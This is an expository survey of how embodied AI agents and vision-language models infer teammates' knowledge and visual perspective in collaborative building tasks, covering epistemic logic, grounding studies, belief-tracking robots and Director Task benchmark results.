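# How embodied AI agents can infer what their teammates know in group building tasks

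## Group building tasks and the ideas needed to study them

In a group building task, several people assemble one structure, and the information about it is divided among them. Psychologists use these tasks to study how people make themselves understood, and AI researchers use them to test whether an embodied agent can follow or join a team whose members know different things. An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a robot or a simulated body. It has to work out what each teammate knows from where they look and what they say and do.

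### The Distributed Partial Information Puzzle

The Distributed Partial Information Puzzle is a demanding recent example of a group building task. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026), four people sat around a table with a supply of large Lego blocks. Three were directors, each with a tablet showing one side of a target structure, and nobody told them which side they held. The fourth person, the builder, had no picture but was the only one who could touch the blocks. Directors may not show their pictures to anyone, although all four people can see the board, according to a later account of the rules in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026). A director's knowledge of the target can therefore affect the structure only through speech or gesture.

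The target is three units wide, three units deep and three layers high, where a unit is the width of a square block. All its blocks are square or rectangular, and its walls have no gaps. If the three pictures show the front, left and right, each front corner appears in two of them. A rectangular block that runs along the front wall to a corner looks long from the front and square from the side, so two directors can correctly describe the same block in different ways. The centre and the middle of the back, two of the nine positions in each layer, don't appear in any picture.

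The task ends when all three directors agree that the structure fits their views, but the group succeeds only if the structure matches the three original pictures. A team can therefore finish the task believing it has succeeded when the structure is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues recorded almost 20 hours of video of 33 groups, including sessions with a harder variant that had a larger footprint, curved blocks and gaps. They annotated 10 groups, all doing the simpler version. These groups took 703.53 seconds on average, but that includes one group that worked for nearly 54 minutes and never produced a correct structure. Without that group, the mean is 423.52 seconds, about seven minutes, with a range from under three minutes to just over thirteen. The nine remaining groups averaged 190 utterances, 33 block moves and 23 gestures. Nine groups are too few to establish how long people in general need.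 The participants were also mostly young adults, and only 14 of the 31 whose native language was recorded were native speakers of English, the language of the task.

### Where an agent could sit

An agent acting as the builder starts with no knowledge of the target and has to reconstruct three walls from the directors' descriptions. When a director asks for a blue block "on the left", the agent must work out whose left is meant, which wall the block belongs on, and whether it is the same blue block the agent already placed for another director. Two directors who seem to contradict each other may be describing two faces of one corner, or one of them may have misread the tablet. The agent also needs to know whom to ask, because some positions are visible to only one director.

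As a director, the agent would be sure of only one wall. It would have to work out how that wall joins the others, how the builder understood its last instruction, and whether to give way when another director objects. Even if the structure looked right from its own side, the agent could not tell whether the other two walls were right.

The third role is an observer who helps. This agent has no picture and moves no blocks. It must infer all three private views and what each person has understood so far, then judge whether a remark would be worth the interruption. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) describes "overhearing agents" that join a conversation only when they have something useful to add.

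An observer's standing in the group affects what speakers can assume it knows. The psychologist Herbert Clark distinguished side participants, whom the others accept as part of the conversation without addressing them directly, from overhearers, who just happen to hear it. *Do You Know What I Know?* explains that speakers may assume a side participant has kept up with everything said, while an overhearer has no duty to keep track. A robot that the team has welcomed to the table could count as a side participant, but a camera on the ceiling probably could not.

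An agent has to handle some tasks whatever its role in the group. *Multi-party open-ended conversation with a social robot* lists recognising who is speaking, managing turns, and tracking the group and its goals. Language models have so far played builder and director in a text-only simulation of the puzzle, where most of these tasks are unnecessary.

### What one block can teach about knowledge

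Suppose a green square block belongs in the middle of the bottom row of the front wall. Only Director 1, who holds the front view, can see it in a picture, so its position is Director 1's private knowledge.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, worked out a vocabulary for such cases with networks of computers in mind. For a fact φ, they write Sφ when someone in the group knows it and Eφ when everyone does. At the start of the session S holds for the green block and E does not. If Director 1 whispers the position to each of the others in turn, E becomes true, and the knowledge is now shared. Yet Director 2 has no idea that Director 3 knows. Halpern and Moses write E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", E³φ for the next level up, and so on. A fact is common knowledge, Cφ, when every level holds at once:

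Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Had Director 1 announced the block's position aloud, with everyone plainly listening, all the levels would have come at a stroke.

Distributed knowledge, written Dφ, is weaker than all of these. A group has distributed knowledge of φ if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ, even if no actual member does. Suppose Director 1's bottom row runs blue, green, red, and Director 2's runs yellow, white, blue, and neither knows which side they hold. If no other ends of the walls match, the two blue blocks must be the same block at a shared corner, and the green block sits just around that corner from Director 2's white one. No one at the table knows this yet, but the group has distributed knowledge of it. Most of the work in the puzzle is turning distributed knowledge into knowledge that the builder can use.

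*Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) compares 12 definitions of the term, which differ over what members may share, in what order, and whether one member or all of them must end up knowing the fact. On one reading, people can pool only what they can state in a formal language of knowledge, while on another they can use any means, including pointing. This difference matters in a Lego task because a director who cannot describe a position can often still point to it. The same paper notes that a fact can stop being true when people pool what they know. For example, "The block is green and the builder does not know it" may be distributed knowledge between a director and the builder, but it becomes false once they pool their knowledge and the builder learns the block is green.

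Common ground is what the members of a group all accept and take one another to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) distinguishes it from merely shared information with an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men have the information, but it is common ground between them only if she writes to them jointly. Unlike common knowledge, common ground can be false, so a group can finish the puzzle and get it wrong. This happens if all four accept that the green block goes on the left, and each sees that the others accept it, but the picture has it in the middle.

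Philosophers disagree about how many levels of belief common ground requires. Some definitions stop at three (both people believe something, both believe that both believe it, and both believe that in turn), while others continue without end. The encyclopedia contains a good objection to the infinite version, which is that people may be entitled to draw each further conclusion without having drawn it. An agent with finite memory can write down only a finite number of levels one by one, so its designers have to choose where to stop.

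Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others. For example, a builder might reach for a blue block to fill the middle of the front wall, where the director's picture shows a green one. A director who uses theory of mind would attribute the mistake to missing information rather than carelessness, because the builder has never seen the picture and may not have been told that the block should be green. Researchers disagree about how reliably adults use this ability in conversation. The editorial *Models of Reference* calls reference, the use of words to pick things out, a key battleground. One camp holds that people start from their own knowledge and correct for the other person afterwards, while the other holds that common ground, the knowledge people share, shapes interpretation from the start.

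### How two people ground an instruction

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, filmed pairs of Stanford students on a simpler building task. The director had a finished Lego model behind a screen, and the builder had to make an identical one from loose blocks. Each pair built ten models of six to eight large blocks, in shapes that resembled nothing familiar. A low barrier hid the builder's hands and blocks from the director in 14 pairs, while the director could see them in another 14. On half the trials, a higher barrier also hid the partners' faces from each other. Ten more directors taped their instructions, and ten builders later worked from the tapes.

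Pairs built a model in 90 seconds when the director could see the workspace and in 194 seconds when it was hidden. The 16 pairs whose speech Clark and Krych transcribed used 213 words per model with the workspace visible and 450 with it hidden. Accuracy hardly differed, with errors in five of 140 models when the workspace was visible and seven of 140 when it was hidden. Pairs spent much of the extra time checking their work. In one model from the middle of the session, confirming that a block was in the right place took up 21% of the time with the workspace hidden and 5% with it visible. Pairs were eight seconds faster when they could see each other's faces, but the difference was not statistically significant.

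Builders working from taped instructions got 39% of the models wrong, even though they could pause and rewind as often as they liked. Pairs who could talk, but whose director could not see the blocks, got 5% wrong. The speakers on the tapes seem to have been largely at fault, since one recording led its first builder to get all ten models wrong and a second builder to get nine wrong. Clark and Krych connect this with Schober and Clark's 1989 finding that overhearers misunderstand more often than the people a speaker is addressing. Speakers correct misunderstandings they notice, but they do not watch overhearers for them, so an observing agent starts with the same disadvantage.

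Clark and Krych call this process grounding. Partners try to reach the mutual belief that they have understood each other well enough for current purposes. When both partners can see the blocks, much of this happens without speech. One director asked for a short blue block, and the builder picked one up. The director glanced at it and confirmed the choice by going straight on to say where it should go.

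In 16 video clips from eight pairs, the researchers counted 332 separate actions by builders. In about 40% of them, the builder "poised" a block, holding it just above the spot where it might belong, and in another fifth the builder held up a block for inspection. Both actions worked as questions. Builders also visibly held back 29 times, for instance by keeping a block high above the model, and the director responded with more information every time. On average, builders began to poise a block 0.58 seconds before the director finished describing where it went, and directors broke off their own sentences at least 44 times to deal with what a builder was doing. A director who said nothing for longer than roughly 0.3 to 1 second implied that the spot was wrong, so a robot director that needed two seconds to process the scene would risk implying this by accident.

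The puzzle resembles the visible-workspace condition in Clark and Krych's experiment, since everybody can see the board. In that experiment, the director had the whole model, so a quick "yes" was enough to confirm a block's placement. In the puzzle, each director has only one wall, so a "yes" covers only that side, and a block at a front corner needs a "yes" from two directors.

### What a third and fourth person add

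Two people have one set of common ground, but four people form eleven groups of two or more (six pairs, four trios and the full group), and each group can have its own. At a small table, everyone hears most remarks, so the common ground is largely the same across groups. It differs when someone misses an instruction while studying a tablet, or misses a gesture hidden behind another person's arm.

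People can keep track of differences in what their partners know, up to a point. In *Aim Low* (Yoon and Brown-Schmidt, 2018), a director instructed two listeners who differed in how well they knew the labels for the objects. Directors gave longer descriptions to the listener who shared less common ground with them, and when they addressed both at once, they designed the description for the less knowledgeable one. Doing this takes more effort in larger groups. *Audience Design in Multiparty Conversation* (Yoon and Brown-Schmidt, 2019) found that speakers could track what up to four partners knew, and that with three or four addressees they designed their words around the group's combined knowledge. One listener may not understand a remark designed this way, so an agent should not assume that everyone who heard it could use it.

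Listeners may also have to interpret requests from speakers who see different things. Zheng and Sun (2025), in *Understanding perspective-taking in multiparty conversations*, placed participants in front of a shelf with two speakers on the far side, who took turns asking for objects. When one speaker could see more of what the participant saw than the other, participants interpreted each request according to what the speaker making it could see. They also compared the two speakers' views, which helped them choose objects faster and more accurately.

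The number of beliefs about beliefs grows faster than the number of people. For a single fact and two people, there are two beliefs to track at the first level (what each thinks) and two at the second (what each thinks the other thinks). For four people, there are four at the first level, 12 at the second and 36 at the third. An agent sometimes needs to track the higher levels, as Halpern and Moses show with an old puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already knew. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time. Neither could have worked this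 out without the announcement, or if the father had told each child privately, because Alice would not have known that Bob knew there was any mud.

The Lego version is less clear-cut. Director 1 quietly tells the builder about the green block while the others are looking at their tablets. Director 2 looks up, sees a green block on the board, and cannot tell whether the builder was following an instruction or guessing. Director 2 may well ask the builder to move it.

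In a group of more than two people, it can be unclear who is speaking to whom, a problem that pairs don't have. VanderHoeven and colleagues reproduce an exchange from the puzzle recordings in which Director 1 says only "The long." The builder remarks that a block is yellow, Director 1 agrees, and the builder then asks which one is green. Director 3 answers that it is the bottom one. The builder then takes a red block off the board to correct the one beneath it. The question about the green block may have been meant for Director 1, Director 3 or anyone who could help.

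Human observers also find it hard to tell who is being addressed. In *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue*, Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label the addressee of 3,078 turns in three-person Japanese conversations, using gaze and gesture as well as words. The annotators' agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most common label, at 38%, was "everyone". Mori and colleagues argue that the disagreement is more than annotator error. They gave each listener a value between 0 and 1 for how far a turn was directed at them, and these values were better than yes-or-no labels at predicting who spoke next, where listeners looked and when they murmured assent. The conversations were casual, and talk during building may more often be directed at a particular person, but an agent that treats one addressee as certain for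 every utterance will often be guessing.

Machine results depend heavily on which turns the test includes. According to *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, named the right addressee 80.9% of the time in recorded three-person conversations, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 80.6%. Mori and colleagues cite a much better 2026 result, an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.9, for turns that single out one next speaker. *BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, November 2026) used a microphone array to mark on the camera image where each voice came from. Over 9,498 utterances, this raised a vision-language model's accuracy at naming the speaker from 54% to 74%, but its accuracy at naming the addressee changed by only about two points, because telling one addressee from the whole group depends more on the words than on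 where people are.

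## Working out what each teammate can see

Much of what people know in a building task comes from what they have seen. If a director was looking at a tablet when the builder moved a block, the director may think the block is still in its old place and give instructions that make sense only to someone who knows what the director missed. An agent can observe where people are and which way they face, and use this to work out much of what they have seen.

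Psychologists divide this skill into two levels. Level-1 perspective-taking means judging whether another person can see a thing, such as whether Director 2 can see the green block. Level-2 perspective-taking means judging how it looks from where that person is, such as whether the block is on Director 2's left. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence that people handle the two differently. Children learn level 1 earlier. Adults make level-1 judgements quickly and without being asked, but level-2 judgements take effort, and they take longer as the angle between the two viewpoints grows.

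### From a camera image to a record of beliefs

Most robots that work out what their teammates can see follow the same steps. The robot finds the objects and people around it, works out which way each person is facing, checks which objects each person could see, and updates its record of that person's beliefs with only those objects. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete version for a robot that follows someone around a house.

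The robot has a camera that records colour and depth. One model detects objects by name, another traces their outlines, and the depth readings inside each outline give the object's distance. Since the robot knows its own position, it can place the object on a map. The robot looks for people separately in the colour and depth images and accepts a sighting only where the two detections overlap, which removed almost all false sightings. It estimates where someone is looking from the direction their hips and shoulders face, because head direction is hard to read from across a room.

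Next comes the level-1 judgement. Let p be the person's position, g the direction they face, α the width of their field of view, and o the position of an object. The person can see the object if

angle(g, o − p) ≤ α/2, and nothing blocks the straight line from p to o.

Kolb and colleagues' robot checks the line of sight only against walls, because objects rarely hid one another from where the robot and the person stood. At a building table, the structure itself blocks the view. Suppose Director 1's eyes are 50 cm above the table and 60 cm from a finished front wall that is 15 cm high. A line from Director 1's eyes over the top of the wall drops 35 cm in those 60 cm, so it is still 5 cm above the table about 17 cm behind the wall. Director 1 cannot see any part of a 5 cm block within that 17 cm, although someone across the table may see it.

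In the last step, the robot updates its record of what the person knows. It keeps one list of objects and locations for itself and another for the person. When the person sees an object, the robot copies the object's current location from its own list to the person's and leaves the rest of the person's list unchanged. If the builder swaps a green block behind the wall for a blue one, the robot's own list changes but Director 1's does not, so the robot attributes a false belief to Director 1. If the robot loses sight of a person for a while, it works out a plausible route from where it last saw them to where they reappeared, and adds whatever they would have seen on the way to their list.

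Kolb and colleagues measured accuracy as the average distance that objects on one list would have to move to match the other list. Objects of the same kind are interchangeable, so confusing two identical green blocks doesn't count as an error. In a simulated house where nothing had moved, the average error was just under 0.25 metres, which they attribute to the simulator not reporting exactly where a character is looking. An error of that size is tolerable for working out which room the cups are in, but it would make the list useless on a table where the blocks are a few centimetres wide. They also ran the system on a real robot but did not measure its accuracy there.

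Torso direction would be unreliable at a table too, since a director can look down at a tablet without turning their body. *Human-Robot Interaction in a Shared Augmented Reality Workspace* (2020) describes a finer approach that combines the robot's view of a person with data from a motion sensor in the person's headset. It also replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a score that rises with the angle between the direction the person is facing and the object. An object just outside the field of view has a low score, because the person only has to turn their head to see it. This suits the puzzle well, because a director looking at a tablet can check the board with a glance.

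Level 2 requires another calculation. Suppose a person's heading makes an angle φ with the map's x-axis, and an object lies at a distance (dx, dy) from them. How far the object is to their left is

left = −dx · sin φ + dy · cos φ,

where a negative result means it is on their right. Take a map with x pointing east and y pointing north. A block 10 cm west of the table's centre is 10 cm to the left of someone sitting at the middle of the south side and facing north (φ = 90°), and 10 cm to the right of someone sitting opposite (φ = −90°). Fischer (2021), in *Bio-inspired robot perception coupled with robot-modeled human perception*, describes a humanoid robot, the iCub, that handled level 1 by tracing lines of sight and level 2 by a process modelled on mental rotation. The arithmetic is exact in either case, so a robot's mistakes come from measuring positions and headings badly, or from not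 knowing whose left the speaker meant.

### Scene graphs that hold false beliefs

*Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built to pass the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a basket, and the child taking the test has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the box, because Sally did not see the marble move.

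Their system describes a scene with a parse graph, which lists the people and objects, where they are, what they look like and who is holding what. Each robot builds a graph from its own camera, and a joint graph combines them. Each robot also keeps a belief graph for every person it has observed. The system searches for the set of graphs, PG, that best explains the images, I:

PG* = argmax p(I | PG) · p(PG)

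The term p(I | PG) is high when the graphs fit what the detectors found in the images. p(PG) is high when the graphs are physically plausible, meaning that objects keep their colour, do not jump across the room, and move with whoever is holding them. Tracking who holds what helps when someone carries a cup out of view. Yuan and colleagues asked the system 2,000 questions about where a cup was at a given time. It answered 88% correctly, compared with 82% when it ignored the people.

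To infer beliefs, the system assumes that people go on believing what they last saw until they learn otherwise, which Yuan and colleagues call the principle of inertia. They tested it on eight scenes filmed by four cameras, in which three people moved 12 to 16 cups. The system correctly identified where a person thought a cup was in 81% of 200 questions, compared with 39% for guessing among cups that looked the same. With a single camera and more kinds of object, it got 94% of 100 questions right and did about as well on false beliefs as on true ones. In one of these scenes, a man leaves a cup of noodles in a microwave and someone else swaps it for their own. The system attributes a false belief to him if the two cups look alike, but not if they are different colours. The same reasoning applies to Lego blocks, because a director who looks up and finds an identical block in the same place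 cannot tell that anyone moved the original.

However, the system does not measure gaze. It assumes that a person saw everything in the camera's view at the last moment they appeared in it, which works well when people leave the room, as Sally does. At a table that nobody leaves, it would assume that all four people know the whole board, including a director who had spent the last minute looking at a tablet.

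### LEAPT and things the robot cannot see

Another weakness of copying locations from the robot's list to a person's list is that the robot can only attribute to people what it has seen itself. Chen, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot and a person assembling a table. The piece the robot is holding blocks its view of the peg and the hole, but the person can see both. It would help the robot to realise this and ask the person.

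LEAPT is a neural network trained to generate the parts of a scene the robot cannot see. It divides its description of the world into a part the robot can observe, s, and a part it cannot, h, and learns which values of h are likely given s. To estimate someone's beliefs, it draws several samples of h, each a possible state of the hidden part of the world. It uses each sample to build a complete picture of the scene, then generates the view from the person's position. It runs these views through a version of the robot's own model, as though the robot had been standing in the person's place, and the output is an estimate of what the person believes. If the samples differ widely, the robot should be uncertain about what the person sees. An ordinary version of the network, without the division into s and h, tended to produce one blurry average of all the possible worlds and to be overconfident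 in it.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAPT with two such networks on three simulated tasks. In a version of the Sally-Anne test, a person saw which of two boxes held a drill and then walked away. The robot sometimes switched the boxes afterward. When it did, LEAPT predicted the person's outdated belief, but the other networks failed to. In another task, the person looked at one of six objects on a screen that the robot could not see. LEAPT's guesses covered all six at first, then narrowed to the brown objects when the person said the object was brown, and to one when the person added that it was a table. The other networks did better than LEAPT at this last step, when no uncertainty remained. In the third task, the table assembly, LEAPT was mostly more accurate.

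Chen and colleagues also tested LEAPT with 12 people in virtual reality, and it estimated their beliefs significantly more accurately than the other networks did. However, the researchers inferred those beliefs from what each participant had told the robot instead of measuring them, so the study shows only that LEAPT kept better track of what people's words implied. LEAPT also requires the person's exact location, and it assumes that people draw the same conclusions as the robot would from the same view.

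### What has followed

*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) relaxes some of these assumptions for a person and a robot who split up and meet again. The planner separates facts that a returning person can observe from facts they cannot. For example, someone returning to the building table can see that a block has moved but not that a director has already approved the move. The robot can use this distinction to predict, before the two separate, where its beliefs will differ from the person's.

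Kolb and colleagues extended belief tracking to a three-dimensional house, where the robot uses only its own camera. In their simulated test, a person comes home to find that most of the objects have moved and walks around to look while the robot follows. The robot then lists the objects that the person is still wrong about and uses a language model to pick those that matter for what the person wants to do next, such as cooking.

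Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, drop the assumption that the robot knows how wide a person's field of view is. Their robot starts with several candidate widths, θ, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one whenever the person acts:

b_t(θ) ∝ P(action | history, θ) · b_{t−1}(θ)

Suppose a builder needs a blue block and one is off to the side. The robot treats a narrow and a wide field of view as equally likely, and expects a builder to overlook the block 80% of the time with a narrow view and 20% with a wide one. If the builder overlooks it, the probability of a narrow view rises from 50% to 80%, and a second oversight raises it to 94%. This inference works only if the builder wanted a blue block. Fu and colleagues found that a robot has to infer what people are trying to do at the same time as what they can see, or it will mistake the effects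 of one for the effects of the other.

In tests with 12 people, participants in a cooking game finished more than three times as many subtasks when the robot helped where they could see it. In a driving game, they had fewer collisions when the other cars deliberately stayed out of their view. The robot had complete information about the scene, which a robot at a crowded table would not have.

### Vision-language models and other viewpoints

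These robots calculate lines of sight explicitly. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, has to judge from the picture what someone can see. Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before they answer. Their Rotating Figure Task shows a person in a room from above, with one or two symbols on the floor. An arrow shows which way the person is facing, because the models had trouble telling without it. Each model answered about 27,000 questions, with the person turned at every possible angle.

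The level-1 questions included whether the person could see the symbol. The hardest level-2 question was which symbol the person saw on their left or right, where a 6 might look like a 9 to them. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models by the angle between the person's viewpoint and the model's.

| Question and model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the symbol? GPT-4o | 70% | 67% | 74% | 78% |
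| Can the person see the symbol? o4-mini | 99% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
| Can the person see the symbol? o3 | 77% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Which symbol is on the person's left or right? GPT-4o | 75% | 42% | 17% | 2% |
| Which symbol is on the person's left or right? o4-mini | 80% | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| Which symbol is on the person's left or right? o3 | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |

People are highly accurate on the simpler questions in this task, but get slower as the angle grows. When asked only what symbol the person saw, the reasoning models instead did best if the person faced the same way as the model or the opposite way, and worse in between. For example, o4-mini scored 45% at the smallest angles, 28% and 32% at the middle ones, and 57% at the largest. Prunty and colleagues suspect that the models use a shortcut, flipping the symbol or swapping left and right whenever the person faces them. This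 would work for a teammate across a table but not for one around the corner, and a table with four people usually has both.

The Director Task, which Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000, tests whether people use another person's view when they act. A director and a participant sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and some of the slots have backs that block the director's view. The director asks for "the small candle", but the smallest candle is in a blocked slot, so the director must mean a larger one. In a 2004 study by Epley and colleagues, adults still reached for the hidden object 24% of the time, and young children did so 52% of the time.

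Psychologists disagree about whether these errors show a failure of perspective-taking. People can talk about things they cannot currently see, so a participant who picks the hidden candle may have a reason to. But adults make more errors when they follow a director than when they follow a rule that excludes the same objects, which suggests that taking the director's view into account adds difficulty.

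Prunty and colleagues gave their four models a version of the task with a grid of 16 cells and instructions such as "select the rightmost" item. o3 chose correctly 97% of the time when no object hidden from the director fitted the description better, but only 37% of the time when one did. GPT-4o fell from 45% to 13%, and o4-mini from 66% to 17%. o3 had less trouble when the director's left was the model's right, falling only from 85% to 77%, but o4-mini fell from 76% to 11%. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the picture with a grid typed out in text, so trouble reading the image does not explain it. They also told the models in the prompt that the director wanted an item the director could see, which makes picking a hidden one harder to defend.

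FlipSet, a test from *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), seems to show an even larger failure at level 2. Each picture shows a card with a few characters on it and a toy monkey sitting on the far side. The model has to choose which of four options shows what the monkey sees. For a card that reads "81", the correct answer is "18", which is how "81" looks upside down. Wang and colleagues tested 103 open models with up to 90 billion parameters. The average score was 8.96%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and 75.88% of all answers matched the camera's view instead of the monkey's.

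Wang and colleagues also tested the skills separately in 24 of these models. The models recognised 90.4% of the time that the monkey's view differed from the camera's, but scored 26.1% when they only had to rotate the characters and 10.3% on the full task. Most did worse on the full task than their scores on the two parts would predict, so the researchers conclude that the models have both skills but cannot combine them.

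The pictures give reason to doubt this conclusion. The card stands upright with its back to the monkey, so the monkey would see a blank card or, if the card were transparent, a mirror image. The upside-down view that counts as correct is what someone would see from across a table if the card lay flat. One model reasoned that a "q" would look like a "p" from the other side, which is right for a mirror image, but the answer counted as correct was "b". The near-chance score on plain rotation does not depend on where the monkey sits, so it is better evidence that these models were weak at part of what level 2 requires.

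Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave a simpler Director Task to nine newer models from several companies. Each of its 12 scenes shows coloured blocks on a table, with a partition that hides one of them from a director on the far side. If the director asks for the largest block to be moved and that block is hidden from them, the right choice is the largest one the director can see. The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning.

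When Zhang and colleagues asked nine models which blocks the director could see, the models were right 71.3% of the time. When a separate prompt asked only which block to move, they were right 12.0% of the time and moved the hidden block 77.8% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose correctly in all 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none. Seven of the nine models also took a control test in which the partition hid nothing from the director. Each of them chose correctly in at least 11 of the 12 scenes, so they could tell which block was largest.

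Zhang and colleagues then asked both questions together, starting with what the director could see. The share of correct moves rose from 12.0% to 59.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from none right to all 12, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 went from none to 10, and GPT-5.4 stayed at none. This suggests that many of the models could work out what the director could see but did not use that information without a reminder.

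### What happens when a test asks about the director's view

Two months later, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, found the opposite effect with a very similar task. They made 160 scenes, each with three or four numbered cubes and a partition that hid the largest cube from the director. One version of the prompt asked the model to list the blocks the director could see and then answer, "The director says 'move the largest block' to you. Which number will you move?" The other version was identical except that it left out the question about what the director could see. Each model saw every scene five times in each version, which made 800 replies per version. The table shows how often the models wrongly chose the hidden block.

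| Model | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 0.3% |

The question raised the rate of wrong choices by 12 to 88 percentage points in six GPT models, even though these models nearly always listed the right blocks. It made no clear difference to Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely available model at the time, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies. Guo and colleagues did not test it without the question, so the size of any effect is unknown, but the question could have caused very few errors.

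Guo and colleagues think the question changes how the model interprets the request that follows. They compare this to a known effect in surveys, where people asked about their relationship and then about their life as a whole may leave the relationship out of the second answer because they assume the interviewer wants something new. Similarly, a model that has just described the director's view may interpret "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view, in which the hidden block is the largest.

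Several of their comparisons support this explanation. First asking the GPT models how many blocks were on the table, instead of what the director could see, changed their choices by at most 5.4 points, so answering a question first is not enough to cause the effect. Telling the models which blocks the director could see had much less effect than asking them. In three GPT models, asking about the director's view first raised wrong choices by 49 to 88 points when the models then had to choose a move. When they instead had to say which block the director meant, it raised wrong choices by no more than 3.6 points.

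The wording of the request mattered too. Changing it to "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced wrong choices by 12 to 76 points in the six GPT models, while "Which number is on the block that you will move?" increased them in four of the six. In 318 of the 334 cases where Qwen3.8-27B chose the hidden block after the question, its written reasoning included the fact that the director could not see that block. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it fits the other evidence.

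Guo and colleagues point out that the two tests differ in their labels, scenes and wording, and that their data cannot show which difference explains why the question helped in Zhang and colleagues' test. GPT-5.5 took both tests. With the question, it did about equally well, choosing correctly in 10 of 12 scenes in Zhang and colleagues' test and in 80% of replies in Guo and colleagues'. Without the question, it scored 0 out of 12 in the first and 93% in the second. So for this model, nearly all of the disagreement between the tests comes from its results when it wasn't asked about the director.

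The question may have two effects. It makes the model work out the director's view, which helps if the model would not otherwise have done so, but it also makes the next request sound like a change of subject, which does harm if the model was already going to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering, so the question gave them a step they would otherwise have skipped. Guo and colleagues' models did reason first, and most of them chose well without help, so the question was more likely to harm their answers than improve them. This is a guess, because neither team varied both the amount of reasoning and the wording on the same scenes.

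These results weaken the claim that models know another person's view but fail to use it. Researchers often base that claim on cases where a model describes someone's view correctly and then acts wrongly, and they have reported a similar gap in simulated household tasks. But GPT-5.6 Terra moved the right block in 91% of replies without the question and in 6% with it. A researcher who had seen only the replies with the question would have wrongly concluded that the model could not use the director's view. A test that asks for both a description and an action therefore needs a version that asks only for the action.

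The claim still has some support because Zhang and colleagues asked what the director could see and which block to move in separate prompts, so asking about the director's view cannot have caused the seven scores of zero. The models may still have misunderstood the request. When Guo and colleagues clarified the request in their own prompt by adding a sentence explaining that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and was referring only to visible ones, fewer than 1% of replies combined a correct list with the wrong move. The evidence suggests that many models in 2026 could work out what a director saw in a simple scene, but whether they acted on it depended heavily on the prompt's wording and on whether they had a chance to reason.

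### What a line of sight leaves out

Even a perfect line-of-sight calculation shows only what a person could have seen. Someone facing the board can miss a move while thinking about what to say next, and people forget things they noticed. Fu and colleagues included forgetting in their simulation by having the cook forget where an ingredient was 40 time steps after last seeing it. Most of the other systems assume that people take in everything in view and remember it until they see something different.

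A larger problem in the puzzle is that the most important information is not on the table, where the agent could see it. An agent watching Director 1 look down at a tablet can work out that only Director 1 sees a picture of one wall, but not that the middle block of the bottom row is green. LEAPT's task with the six objects on a screen poses the same problem. The robot knew from the start that the person could see the object, but it could not tell which one it was until the person began to describe it.

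## Recording what people say, show and accept

An agent can learn about things it cannot see by listening to the people who can. To do this, it has to record who said what, which block they meant, and whether the others agreed. Suppose one of three people at a table points and says, "Yeah, that one's twenty." The agent has to turn the sound and video into a statement attributed to the speaker, such as "Person 2 accepts that the green block weighs 20 grams."

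### The Weights Task

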